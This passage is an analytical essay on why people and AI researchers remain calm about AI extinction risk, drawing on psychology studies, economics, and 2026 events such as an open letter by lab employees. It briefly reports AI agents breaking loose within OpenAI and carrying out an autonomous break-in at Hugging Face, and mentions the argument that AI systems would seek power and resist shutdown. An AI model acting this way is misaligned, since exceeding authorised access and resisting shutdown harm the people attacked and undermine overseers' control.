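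The best defence of the theory is that an experiment can fail even if the theory is true. Adding a fraction of a word about death may be too weak a reminder to make anyone defend their country, and people facing a real threat to their lives might behave just as Becker described. Pyszczynski and colleagues have argued that anomalous results help researchers refine a theory, and they have a record of changing the procedure after failures. But supporters can blame a failure on the length of the delay, the intensity of the reminder, or the participants' age, culture or self-esteem. Unless they say in advance which combination of conditions will work, almost any result is compatible with the theory.

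### Extinction messages as reminders of death

Trippenbach and colleagues rely on terror management theory in the Seismic Foundation's 2025 paper on how to campaign about AI. They give "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as an example of a message that triggers people's defences, and expect most of the public to dismiss it. They suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with it", and that people who work on AI safety are unusual in being able to do so.

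Trippenbach and colleagues cite evidence from studies of personal death. They use the 1989 paper with the judges to support the claim that people avoid or reject information about mortality, but the judges didn't avoid any information. They answered questions about death and then set bail for a defendant. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite research on conversations between cancer patients and the people close to them, and a marketing study in which reminders of death made people more resistant to change. They call the step from such studies to AI "inferential".

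Their claim can be true only if a message about extinction first makes readers think about their own deaths. It may well do so, but a reader could also picture ruined cities or a scene from *The Terminator* without thinking of herself. A researcher could check this with the word puzzle that Rife and colleagues used.

Readers would then have to respond by dismissing the message, which the theory doesn't clearly predict. If people defend whatever worldview they already have, a software engineer who believes in technological progress might become more hostile to the warning, while a devout Christian who thinks machines should never rule over people might become more hostile to AI. The message would then divide the public without necessarily leaving it calm. The immediate defences are just as ambiguous. Some readers might stop reading, but others might try to reduce the danger by signing a petition,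 which is what the Seismic Foundation wants.

Some of the foundation's own findings also fit the theory poorly. Its focus groups repeatedly brought up two teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and the surge in searches for "AI suicide" suggests that people sought out such stories, even though these stories are also about death. Trippenbach and colleagues would say that a parent can easily imagine losing a child, while an AI takeover is abstract. That is plausible, but it would explain the different reactions without appealing to fear of death.

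Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't fit the claim well either. Headlines about catastrophe made participants rate AI as more dangerous, even though they answered immediately after reading, when, according to the theory, people should be trying hardest to dismiss thoughts of death. But the experiments couldn't measure avoidance, because participants had agreed to read whatever the researchers gave them, and some might have scrolled past the same headlines at home.

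People may avoid the subject simply because thinking about extinction is unpleasant and seldom useful. That would explain why someone switches off the news, and unlike terror management theory, it doesn't imply that she also becomes more patriotic. The Seismic Foundation's advice to talk about jobs and children doesn't depend on the theory either, because it is based on which messages people preferred.

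Treger and colleagues came close to testing extinction itself as a reminder of death in their first study. Some participants wrote about either their own death or dental pain, while 47 wrote about all human life suddenly ending and 60 about losing all their friends and family. The researchers expected both of these topics to have the same effect as thinking about one's own death, but neither group differed significantly from the 41 people who wrote about dental pain.

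This is weak evidence against Seismic's claim. With groups of that size, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more (√(16 ÷ 44) ≈ 0.6). The participants weren't thinking about AI, and they judged a prostitute and an immigrant's essay rather than a warning about extinction. Most importantly, writing about one's own death had no effect in this study either, so the study can't show whether the prospect of human extinction affects people in the same way.

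A direct test could randomly assign people to read about extinction from AI, job losses from AI, their own risk of dying from heart disease, or dental pain. Some in each group would do the word puzzle immediately and others after a delay. The rest would skip the puzzle, since it might itself remind them of death, and would instead choose whether to read more about AI or sign a petition. If the extinction and heart disease messages both made people think of death, and both reduced interest in AI more than the other two messages did, that would be good evidence for the Seismic Foundation's explanation. If only the extinction message reduced interest, the cause would more likely be specific to that message. For example, people might find it too abstract or not believe it.

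## Comparing extinction with one's own death

Everyone knows that they will die, yet most people seldom think about it. They may treat human extinction the same way, as something terrible that they can do little about. If people can live calmly knowing that they will die, they can presumably do the same with the possibility of extinction. This comparison doesn't depend on terror management theory.

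### What Yampolskiy, Hinton and Musk said

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks nobody could control a superintelligent AI. On the podcast Triggernometry (2026), a host asked him how ordinary people could protect their families. He answered "Not much", apart from voting for politicians who understood the danger, and compared the situation to "the whole concept of aging and dying". He said people have always known that they, their children and their friends would die, and that the average person did nothing about it. In this comparison, AI changes only the cause of death and perhaps the date, though the date might stay the same for a 95-year-old.

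Yampolskiy thinks people are wrong to be calm about either human extinction from AI or their own death. In his view, a sane world would spend about 90% of its budget on fighting ageing, a problem he believes an AI system built only for that purpose could largely solve.

Geoffrey Hinton compares an AI takeover to a serious illness. He lost two wives to cancer, and in Tech Stuff's *The Story* (2025) he recalled that Rosalind went into denial and tried to treat her cancer with homeopathy, while Jackie was very realistic. When he thinks that AI will probably take over, as he sometimes does, he sees the same choice between denial and realism. He favours realism, which to him means doing everything possible to prevent a takeover but also asking how people might survive one.

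Being realistic has not made the danger easier for Hinton to bear. In The Diary Of A CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), he said that people can see the threat intellectually, but "it's very hard to come to terms with it emotionally", and that he hadn't yet managed to. At 77, he was worried about his children and his younger relatives and friends rather than himself, and said he didn't like to think about what could happen to them. Yet he also described warning people about AI as his main mission, which suggests that a person can avoid picturing a danger and still work hard to prevent it.

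The host, Steven Bartlett, also played an older clip in which Elon Musk said that he needed "deliberate suspension of disbelief in order to remain motivated". Musk had been asked what careers he would recommend to his children, and he wondered why he should give up time with friends and family to build companies if AI could eventually do all the work. The clip shows him setting aside an unwelcome belief about AI so that he can carry on working. It doesn't show how he copes with the risk of extinction, although the quotation can seem to be about that out of context.

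### How extinction differs from one's own death

Death is certain, whereas Hinton often puts the chance of AI wiping people out at 10–20%, a figure he admits is only a gut feeling. The accountant from the earlier example gave a 10% chance over 20 years. If she is a 40-year-old American, her chance of dying from all other causes by the age of 60 is roughly 8%. AI would raise her total chance of dying by then to about 17% (10% + 0.9 × 8%). The comparison works well for her own survival, since she already lives calmly with the 8% and it isn't very strange that she lives calmly with the 10% too.

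However, Yampolskiy is wrong that people do nothing about death. The United States spends more than a sixth of its economic output on health care, and Americans also wear seat belts, give up smoking and buy life insurance. He might reply that most health spending goes on treating diseases and very little on ageing. Even so, a society that treated extinction the way it treats death would spend heavily on postponing it, even though people would rarely think about it.

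Nobody has found a way to avoid death, but AI can cause extinction only if people build it. "Not doing things is very easy," Yampolskiy said on the podcast The Great Simplification in September 2026. Holding back is easy for one company but much harder for all of them at once, and he wants the United States and China to make them stop together. Hinton doesn't expect anyone to slow AI down, because it is too useful and the competition is too strong, but he thinks research might make it safe. Humanity may therefore be able to prevent extinction, but the accountant, acting alone, almost certainly can't, which makes extinction look more like death from her position than from a government's.

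People also have a lifetime to get used to death. They lose grandparents, go to funerals and see the bereaved slowly recover. Religions, mourning customs and inheritance laws help them. Nobody has had similar preparation for extinction. A 70-year-old who is calm about dying may have thought about it for decades. If she is just as calm about extinction, that may be because she has never thought about it.

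The greatest difference is that extinction leaves no survivors. Many people find their own death easier to accept because their children will outlive them, or because others will continue their work. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine that they would live a long life and die peacefully, but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth 30 days after their death. He suspected that many of them would lose interest in projects such as cancer research, even though the asteroid would not shorten their own lives. If he is right, people's calm about their own death depends partly on the belief that humanity will go on without them. They can't apply the same calm to extinction, because extinction would make that belief false.

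Extinction would also leave no one to remember the dead. Yampolskiy pointed out on Triggernometry that an AI developer who wants a place in history would not be remembered even as a villain, because there would be no history books.

### Calm about what can and cannot be avoided

Worry is useful if it leads someone to improve the outcome. Suppose two patients each have a tumour that will kill them within a year unless it is treated. No treatment exists for the first, so he loses nothing by spending the year calmly with his family. The second could have an operation with a 60% chance of curing her. Calm harms her only if it stops her from booking the operation, because she then gives up that chance.

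When people compare extinction with death, they may be treating the second patient's situation as if it were the first's. Being calm about AI becomes a mistake if it takes the place of something worth doing. Hinton's comparison with cancer is more useful than Yampolskiy's comparison with ageing, because a person with cancer doesn't know whether she will die of it and may be able to change the outcome.

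People who can't do much alone may still be able to act effectively as a group. Suppose a campaign by ten million people would be enough to win a treaty against superintelligent AI, but each of them stays out because one more supporter would make no difference. Each is nearly right about their own effect, but because they all stay out, there is no treaty. Treating a danger as unavoidable can therefore help make it unavoidable, whereas people will eventually die however they regard death.

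### Accepting a fact but avoiding what it implies

Stanley Cohen distinguished three kinds of denial in *States of Denial* (2001), a book about how people respond to atrocities and suffering. In literal denial, people reject the facts. In interpretive denial, they accept the facts but give them a more harmless meaning. In implicatory denial, they accept the meaning but avoid acting on it. After the break-ins of summer 2026, someone in literal denial might have claimed that AI agents had not attacked anyone, and someone in interpretive denial might have claimed that the attack was just a badly designed test. Someone in implicatory denial would have agreed that the attack was an alarming sign of what was coming, and then changed the subject.

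The sociologist Kari Norgaard described this kind of denial in *Living in Denial* (2011), a study of a Norwegian town she calls Bygdaby. The winter of 2000–01 was unusually warm there. Snow came late, the ski resort had to make its own, and the lake ice was too thin for much fishing. The residents knew about climate change and talked about the strange weather, but they seldom wrote to the newspaper about the problem or pressed politicians to act. After living there for months and interviewing many residents, Norgaard concluded that the subject made them feel helpless, afraid and guilty, partly because Norway had grown rich from oil, and that they kept it out of everyday conversation to avoid those feelings.

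Norgaard's study of one town can't show how common avoidance is. Residents who thought their town was too small to affect the climate also had a sensible reason for doing nothing. But some of them told Norgaard that people were protecting themselves from the subject of climate change, which is better evidence of avoidance than their inaction alone.

An engineer at an AI company is in a similar position to the residents of Bygdaby, because taking the danger seriously would raise awkward questions about her income. The accountant has less to feel guilty about, but she may feel just as helpless. A researcher could test whether the accountant is in implicatory denial by making it easier for her to act, for example by giving her a letter to her representative that only needs a signature. If she signs it, she was probably busy before. If she agrees that she should send it but finds a reason not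 to, denial is more likely.

### Fear without a remedy

If people avoid a subject because they feel helpless, frightening them should move them to act only if they know of something that would help. Psychologists have studied this mostly with health warnings. In 1965 Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave students at Yale pamphlets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. Some students also received a map showing the campus health centre and advice on planning a visit. About 28% of this group got vaccinated, compared with 3% of those who did not get these instructions. The more frightening pamphlets did not lead more students to get vaccinated.

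In 1992 Kim Witte proposed a theory that could explain such results. When people feel threatened, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they think both are true, they try to reduce the danger. If not, they try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated. On this theory, a warning about AI extinction that offers no remedy could make people less willing to think about the risk.

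*Appealing to Fear* (2015), a review by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, casts doubt on that prediction. They combined 127 papers with about 27,000 participants and found that frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The messages worked better if they also told people they could do something about the danger, but they had some effect even without this. The review found no conditions in which the messages backfired.

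Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues had reached a less encouraging conclusion in 2013. They considered only experiments that varied both the threat and people's confidence in the remedy, and that measured what people did. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only if people were confident that they could act. Very few experiments met these conditions, so the disagreement may partly reflect the lack of direct evidence.

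We can't learn much about AI from either review. Most of the messages that Tannenbaum and colleagues studied were about personal health, where the remedy is often obvious. A smoker who reads a leaflet about lung cancer knows that she should stop smoking, even if the leaflet doesn't include that advice, but someone who reads about an AI takeover may have no idea what to do. Participants in an experiment also usually have to look at the message, whereas people at home can choose not to read about the subject.

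Hinton's own behaviour fits Witte's theory quite well. He told The Diary Of A CEO that fear of cyberattacks was one of the few things that had radically changed what he did. He had split his and his children's money among three Canadian banks and backed up his laptop to a separate drive. He can take no such precaution against superintelligence, the danger he doesn't like to think about. He still campaigns about it, so he has not avoided it altogether.

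Nate Hagens, who hosts The Great Simplification, asked Yampolskiy how to warn people without causing "fear and paralysis". Yampolskiy replied that he hoped for fear and paralysis in people developing superintelligence. He wants them to stop, and a developer too frightened to continue would do so. An accountant, who is not developing superintelligence, would suffer from the fear without making anyone safer.

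### Extinction risk and impatience

Believing in the danger could also make people less willing to invest in preventing it, even if they don't avoid the subject. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), a paper by two economists, argues that extinction risk makes people more impatient because it gives them less reason to wait for future benefits.

Suppose that each year a woman has a probability m of dying from something that affects only her, and humanity has a probability M of going extinct. If she cares only about herself, a benefit t years from now has (1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t of the weight it would have today. Both risks reduce the weight in the same way, because she would die in either case.

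Now suppose she cares about her descendants as much as herself, and that births in her family exactly replace deaths. If she dies, someone else in the family will enjoy the benefit, so her own risk of death drops out of the formula and the weight becomes (1 − M)^t. The risk of extinction remains because extinction would leave no descendants to benefit. Growiec and Prettner therefore expect a rise in extinction risk to make people at least as impatient as an equal rise in their own risk of death, and more impatient if they care about their descendants.

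If the risk of extinction is 10% a year, a benefit 30 years away counts for only about 4% as much as it would without that risk (0.9^30 ≈ 0.042). A couple who believed this would have little reason to save for a distant retirement. But 10% is an extremely pessimistic estimate, since it implies a 96% chance of extinction within 30 years. The accountant's estimate comes to about 0.5% a year, at which the same benefit counts for 85% as much.

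People are already impatient for other reasons. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which the average discount rate was about 33% a year, though economists usually assume about 5% when they model whole economies. Even at 5%, a benefit 30 years away counts for only 23% as much as the same benefit today (1 ÷ 1.05^30 ≈ 0.23). The accountant's belief in extinction risk would reduce this to about 20%, which is unlikely to change many of her decisions.

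#### When a greater danger makes prevention less attractive

Growiec and Prettner call it a paradox that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it. How far this is true depends on how much of the danger a remedy would remove. In the constant-population version of their model, if every year of human survival is equally valuable and M is the yearly probability of extinction, the future is worth 1/M years, because 1 + (1 − M) + (1 − M)² + … = 1/M. The table shows what a permanent reduction in risk would add.

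| Yearly risk without the remedy | Yearly risk with the remedy | Value of the future without it | Value of the future with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 10 years | 11.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 2% | 1% | 50 years | 100 years | 50 years |
| 10% | 0.1% | 10 years | 1,000 years | 990 years |
| 1% | 0.1% | 100 years | 1,000 years | 900 years |

Reducing the annual risk by one percentage point adds about one year of expected life if the risk starts at 10%, but 50 years if it starts at 2%. When the remaining risk is high, people who survive this year will probably not survive many more, so a small improvement gains them little. A remedy that removes nearly all the danger is worth slightly more when the danger is greater. Growiec and Prettner similarly make an exception for remedies that people believe will work, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI. Their paradox therefore applies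 mainly to weak remedies, and campaigners have good reason to argue that their remedy is strong.

Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether people become more impatient when they learn about extinction risk. Even if they do, impatience would explain why they neglect prevention but not why they are calm, since someone who spends her savings because she expects the world to end may still be terrified.

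### Living normally while believing in the danger

Employees of the RAND Corporation, which planned American nuclear strategy during the Cold War, did not pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need the money. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tells this story in *AI*, a guide for people worried about AI. He thinks their view may not have been so crazy, given what they knew about the danger of nuclear war, but he advises readers not to copy them.

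Mowshowitz believes that AI as capable as people would very likely destroy everything of value if developers built it reasonably soon. He still tells his readers to save money, have children if they want them, and avoid debts they don't intend to repay. His main reason is that a normal future could still happen. Even the most pessimistic forecasts he has seen leave enough years for people to suffer the consequences of reckless choices. Someone who takes out a large loan due in 2033 because she expects the world to end first will be in serious trouble if it doesn't. She may also find it harder to admit she was wrong because she staked so much on being right. He adds that living as if there were no tomorrow stops being fun after a few weeks or months, and that people who stay healthy and solvent will be more useful if they ever get a chance to help.

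Critics sometimes accuse worried people of hypocrisy for living like this. Mowshowitz agrees that if somebody says the world will definitely end soon, it is fair to check whether they act accordingly. But most ordinary plans still make sense for somebody who says only that it might end soon. He also warns against concluding that a danger can be ignored because nobody is willing to bet their life on it.

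He doesn't excuse everyone who lives normally. He says that many people who worry about AI cut the belief off from the rest of their thinking and live as if the risk did not exist. He considers this better than despair or financial ruin, but thinks that they and the world still lose something by it. An observer could not easily tell these people from those who follow his advice, because both groups go to work and pay their mortgages, but those who follow his advice have asked whether they could do anything useful.

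#### The "missing mood" objection

Even if normal behaviour is consistent with believing in the danger, a normal mood may not be. A mother who learned that her daughter had a 10% chance of dying would be distraught. If she calmly says that all children, including her own, have the same chance of dying, perhaps she doesn't really believe it. Yudkowsky and Soares raised this "missing mood" objection about AI executives, but it also applies to anyone who says that extinction is fairly likely and seems untroubled.

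Yampolskiy is a good counterexample. He puts the chance of extinction above 99% if anyone builds general superintelligence, yet he makes jokes in interviews, and a host of Triggernometry remarked that he seemed very happy about it. When Hagens asked whether his work had turned the world grey for him, he answered, "No, I love life," and said that was why he was trying to protect it. He has spent about 15 years working on the problem, which is much better evidence of whether he believes his own warnings than his mood is. People get used to bad news, and someone who stayed horrified for 15 years would probably get less done.

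The objection is stronger when a person neither feels worried nor acts on the risk. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, spends her days making AI systems more capable, and has never considered doing anything else. She may have a good reason, such as believing that her work doesn't affect the danger, but a critic can fairly ask for it. If she has never thought about the question, she probably chose the 20% as carelessly as the accountant may have chosen her 10%.

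Alarmed people can have a missing mood too. Someone terrified of extinction should be relieved, or at least curious, when a researcher reports a promising way to control advanced AI. They may have good technical reasons to doubt the method, but if their only reaction is annoyance, they may have become attached to the danger being real.

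## How other people's calm keeps people calm

Most people cannot work out for themselves how dangerous advanced AI is, so they look at how others are reacting. If nobody nearby seems worried, they may reasonably conclude there is little to worry about. But those others may be doing the same, in which case everyone is reassured by a calm that nobody has good grounds for. This differs from Bénabou's model, in which people ignore bad news because it is painful. Here, people would take the news seriously if somebody else did first.

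### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a small room. A few minutes later they let white smoke in through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror, according to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico. Yudkowsky's essay *Bystander Apathy* gives the results. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in 38% of the groups (three out of eight). Of the students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it.

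If the students in groups had behaved as they did alone, somebody would have reported the smoke in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98). Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, even with only eight groups. Many of the students who didn't report the smoke said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't from a fire. Some thought it was steam, and two suggested it was a truth gas to make them answer honestly.

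FORRT's *Bystander Effect* summarises Latané and Darley's two explanations for why people are less likely to help when others are present. Each person may leave the job to somebody else (diffusion of responsibility), or the others' hesitation may hold them back (social inhibition). Only social inhibition can explain calm, because someone who expects a neighbour to call the fire brigade can still be terrified.

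A student who took comfort from the others may have been reasoning sensibly. Suppose he starts out thinking there is a 50% chance the smoke is dangerous, and assumes a person would leave 75% of the time if it were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were harmless. Seeing two people stay is then (0.25 ÷ 0.9)² ≈ 0.08 times as likely if the smoke is dangerous as if it is harmless, so his estimate falls to about 7%. This reasoning is sound if the other two decided independently, but if they were waiting to see what he would do, he could learn almost nothing from their calm.

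Groups don't always fail to act. Skeptoid describes a study of videos of real public conflicts, in which at least one bystander intervened about 90% of the time, and more often when more people were present. A fight is easier to recognise as an emergency than smoke from a vent, and AI extinction risk is more like the smoke. One bystander can also break up a fight or report a fire, but one person warning about AI cannot stop its development.

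### Pluralistic ignorance and thresholds

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people in a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that the others do not. The students are an imperfect example, since many of them had convinced themselves there was no danger and so were not hiding any fear. A clearer example would be a laboratory where most people are afraid of what they are building, but each thinks few of the others are.

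In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that small differences in how many others must act before each person joins in can produce very different results. Suppose that all 100 researchers at a laboratory are privately worried about extinction. Five will say so regardless of what others do. Another 20 will speak once six people have spoken, 40 more once 25 have, and the last 35 once 65 have. Only the first five speak, because the next 20 are waiting for a sixth, so the laboratory looks 95% calm.

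Then one of the last 35 has a bad night and speaks up anyway. With six people speaking, the group of 20 joins in, which makes 26. The group of 40 follows, bringing the total to 66, and then the remaining 34 speak up too. A journalist would report that the laboratory had panicked within a week, although nobody's opinion of AI had changed. But she would see much the same thing if some of the 34 had never been worried and spoke up only because everyone else had.

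Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, resembles the sixth speaker. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that several researchers publicly supported him after he wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". They included Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks at Anthropic and Julie Steele at OpenAI. Marks wrote that, in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they were. If he is right, junior staff who are reassured by their managers' calm are misreading it.

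Other researchers had resigned over safety before, but none had drawn a response like this. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thinks the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs had dried the ground by September. In the example's terms, those events may have lowered everyone's threshold, so that almost any new speaker could have set off the rest.

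### What it costs to sound worried

When the AI researcher David Krueger was new to the field, he trusted his colleagues' calm, even though he already knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down. He later decided that the main causes of their calm were cultural and historical. His essay *Facing AI extinction*, which New Scientist published in 2023, opens with the White House press secretary, who had recently been unable to stop laughing when a reporter asked about the claim that AI could kill everyone on Earth.

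Critch found in 2018 that academics were afraid of looking weird. He says the struggle to get them to acknowledge the danger was a major reason he cut his university post to about one day a week in 2022. People like him can make pluralistic ignorance worse by leaving, because their remaining colleagues have fewer worried people to hear from. But both men were already alarmed when they wrote, and may have mistaken honest disagreement for timidity.

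Failed predictions make speaking up riskier. After the cycles of hype and disappointment that Krueger describes, someone who said that AI might soon surpass people sounded like the enthusiasts who had embarrassed the field before. A researcher who wrongly predicts human-level AI within ten years will look more foolish than one who wrongly predicts it in fifty, because many others will have made the second mistake too. It is reasonable to trust forecasters less after they have been wrong, but their mistakes are weak evidence against someone else's argument.

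The association with science fiction also makes AI risk easier to dismiss. Krueger writes that researchers dismissed outsiders' worries as science fiction, which meant they didn't have to find a mistake in them. Almost any description of an AI takeover will resemble a film, because screenwriters have used most of the possible plots. A speaker can avoid the comparison by staying vague, but then listeners may complain that she hasn't explained how the disaster would happen.

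The word "doomer" covers people who put the chance of extinction at 10% as well as those who put it at 95%. A researcher at the lower end may keep quiet to avoid being confused with those at the upper end. If many people do this, the most extreme views will dominate the public debate, and the label will seem more accurate than it is. Nobody appears to have measured how much the word deters people from speaking. Researchers could do so by showing volunteers the same warning with and without the label and asking whether they would sign it.

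Speaking up has become easier since Krueger's essay, but people who do it still face criticism. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw Hubinger's support for Coxon as either a terrible public relations mistake or a way of marketing Anthropic through fear. The Next Web reports that David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic's stock market listing paused until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. The threat of a delayed listing could discourage employees who own shares in the company from speaking up.

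Some of the people who stay silent are probably calm. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended survey, and the share was about the same in universities and in industry. If fear of employers were hiding a lot of concern, the share would probably be lower in industry. However, a larger group mentioned the control of future advanced AI, which is close to the same worry in more respectable language.

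### The argument that there will be no fire alarm

In 2017 Yudkowsky used the smoke-filled room to explain why he expected people to react too late to advanced AI. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, since most alarms are false. People leave anyway, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm and that nobody will look foolish for going. Philosophers and economists call it common knowledge when each person knows something, knows that the others know it, and knows that the others know she does.

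Yudkowsky argued that AI would produce many warning signs, but none that would serve as a clear alarm. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. They could say the same of any later achievement. Experts would not reliably raise the alarm either. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

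Yudkowsky also tells a story about a conference panel where most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested tasks, including putting away the dishes without breaking any. Yudkowsky concluded that their earlier confidence had been mostly for show. As he partly admits, they may have found his question harder, because a forecast about one task can be wrong even if the general forecast is right.

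He suggests that people who feel too uncertain to act imagine that everyone on Earth gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date and agreed on what to do about it. If acting would then feel much easier, he says, their hesitation is not really about the date. The exercise is useful, but it doesn't isolate embarrassment. Everyone else's agreement would itself be evidence and would make a treaty far more likely to succeed, so even someone with no fear of looking foolish would find it easier to act.

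#### How the argument looks after 2026

*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes a warning shot, such as an AI system trying to escape from a laboratory, from a fire alarm, which is a milestone that people have agreed to treat as a sign that AGI is near. The break-ins of summer 2026 were warning shots. Zvi Mowshowitz went further, subtitling one of his July newsletters, *AI #179 Part 2*, "Hearing The Fire Alarm".

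Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling OpenAI's models "rogue" when OpenAI had directed them to carry out the task. She thought such words led to "groupthink", according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Three months later, Higgins (2026) argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that the panic came from believing the industry's own account. Critics like these think alarm can spread through a group just as calm can.

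An alarm also has to reach everyone at the same time. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that agents began breaking loose within OpenAI in May, that the company disclosed this only in late July, and that outsiders learned in August how much worse it was than the first announcements had implied. Many people had already formed their opinions by then.

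Yudkowsky was therefore right that the warning signs would be open to dispute, but he was too pessimistic about how people would respond. He expected famous heads of AI laboratories to keep mocking the fear of extinction even when AGI was almost complete. He also expected any general panic to start with something like a Hollywood film and focus on fairly trivial dangers. But in 2026 several heads of leading companies called for slower development, and a researcher's resignation started a public argument about extinction itself. He could reply that he had allowed for signs becoming blatant "very soon before the end", in which case nobody will be able to tell whether he was right until AGI arrives.

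A fire alarm works partly because people who hear it already know to leave the building. People who took the break-ins as an alarm had no such plan.

### "Pacing the Frontier" as a test

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned of "a real risk" that AI progress will outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research.

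The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* gives the number of signatures on the first day. By September there were about 1,400. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved at launch shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Coxon and Hubinger were on it, six weeks before the resignation that made them both famous.

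Some signatories saw the letter as a way to reduce pluralistic ignorance. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies may need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that people in the laboratories, in China and in the United States could coordinate once they saw that the others also thought they needed to slow down.

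An earlier letter suggests that speaking out had become easier by 2026. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked for the right to warn the public about risks. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept employees quiet, and six of them (46%) stayed anonymous, The Hill reported. In 2026, only 267 of the first 1,134 signatories (24%) were anonymous.

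But the two letters asked for different things. The first criticised the signatories' employers, while those employers supported the second. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive signed the second letter and that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language. An employee who signs a letter her boss has signed takes little risk, and may even feel some pressure to sign.

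The letter's wording also made it easy to sign. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* praises the letter for asking only for preparation, for saying "pacing" instead of "pause", and for not spelling out the threat to human survival. Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause. Among the signatories, one Anthropic employee called the industry's behaviour "insane and suicidal", another didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, and a data scientist at Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. We therefore can't tell from the number of signatures how many AI workers fear extinction.

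The number of people who didn't sign doesn't show how many disagreed. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The other employees may have disagreed, been afraid, or not opened the email.

#### Whether the letter revealed concern or created it

Some signatories had been concerned since before the letter. Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic explained his signature by linking to an essay on restraining AI development that he had published in March, before the break-ins. Others had changed their minds more recently. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google who had evaluated AI systems for three years, called the latest progress "a shock", and Walker Smith of Meta cited the attack on Hugging Face as an undeniable warning. Krueger guessed that many signatories just felt a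 general unease with several causes.

These comments suggest that the letter revealed some existing concern, and that the break-in and rapid progress had created more. They are weaker evidence about whether the letter itself worried anyone, because people write such comments to explain why they signed, not how signing affected them.

Anonymous surveys could have distinguished between these explanations. Suppose a company had asked its staff in June, on 27 July and again in August how worried they were about extinction, and how worried they thought their colleagues were. If the letter only revealed existing concern, people's own worry would have stayed the same in August while their estimates of their colleagues' worry jumped. If the letter persuaded people, their own worry would have risen in August too. If the break-in frightened them, their worry would already have risen by 27 July. The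 organisers could also check when people signed, since in a cascade, signatures should cluster within teams soon after a respected colleague signs. But signatures could also cluster because friends had independently planned to sign on the first day, so the surveys would be better evidence.

AI companies' chief executives might keep racing even if they all knew that the others were equally frightened. Axios compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Common knowledge of their fears can help them start negotiating, but they also need a way to check that the others have stopped. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes protesters who demanded that the heads of AI companies formally promise to pause if everyone else did. Some of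 those executives had already hinted informally that they might.

### Do people misjudge how worried others are about AI?

If pluralistic ignorance keeps the public calm, people should underestimate how many others worry about AI extinction. No published study seems to have tested this, and the closest evidence suggests the opposite. In an online survey and three laboratory experiments published in June 2026, participants underestimated how positive other people were about AI, and this made them less willing to use it themselves. People who make this mistake may also overestimate how much others fear AI. However, the experiments were about adopting AI tools, and a person can use a chatbot while worrying about what will follow it.

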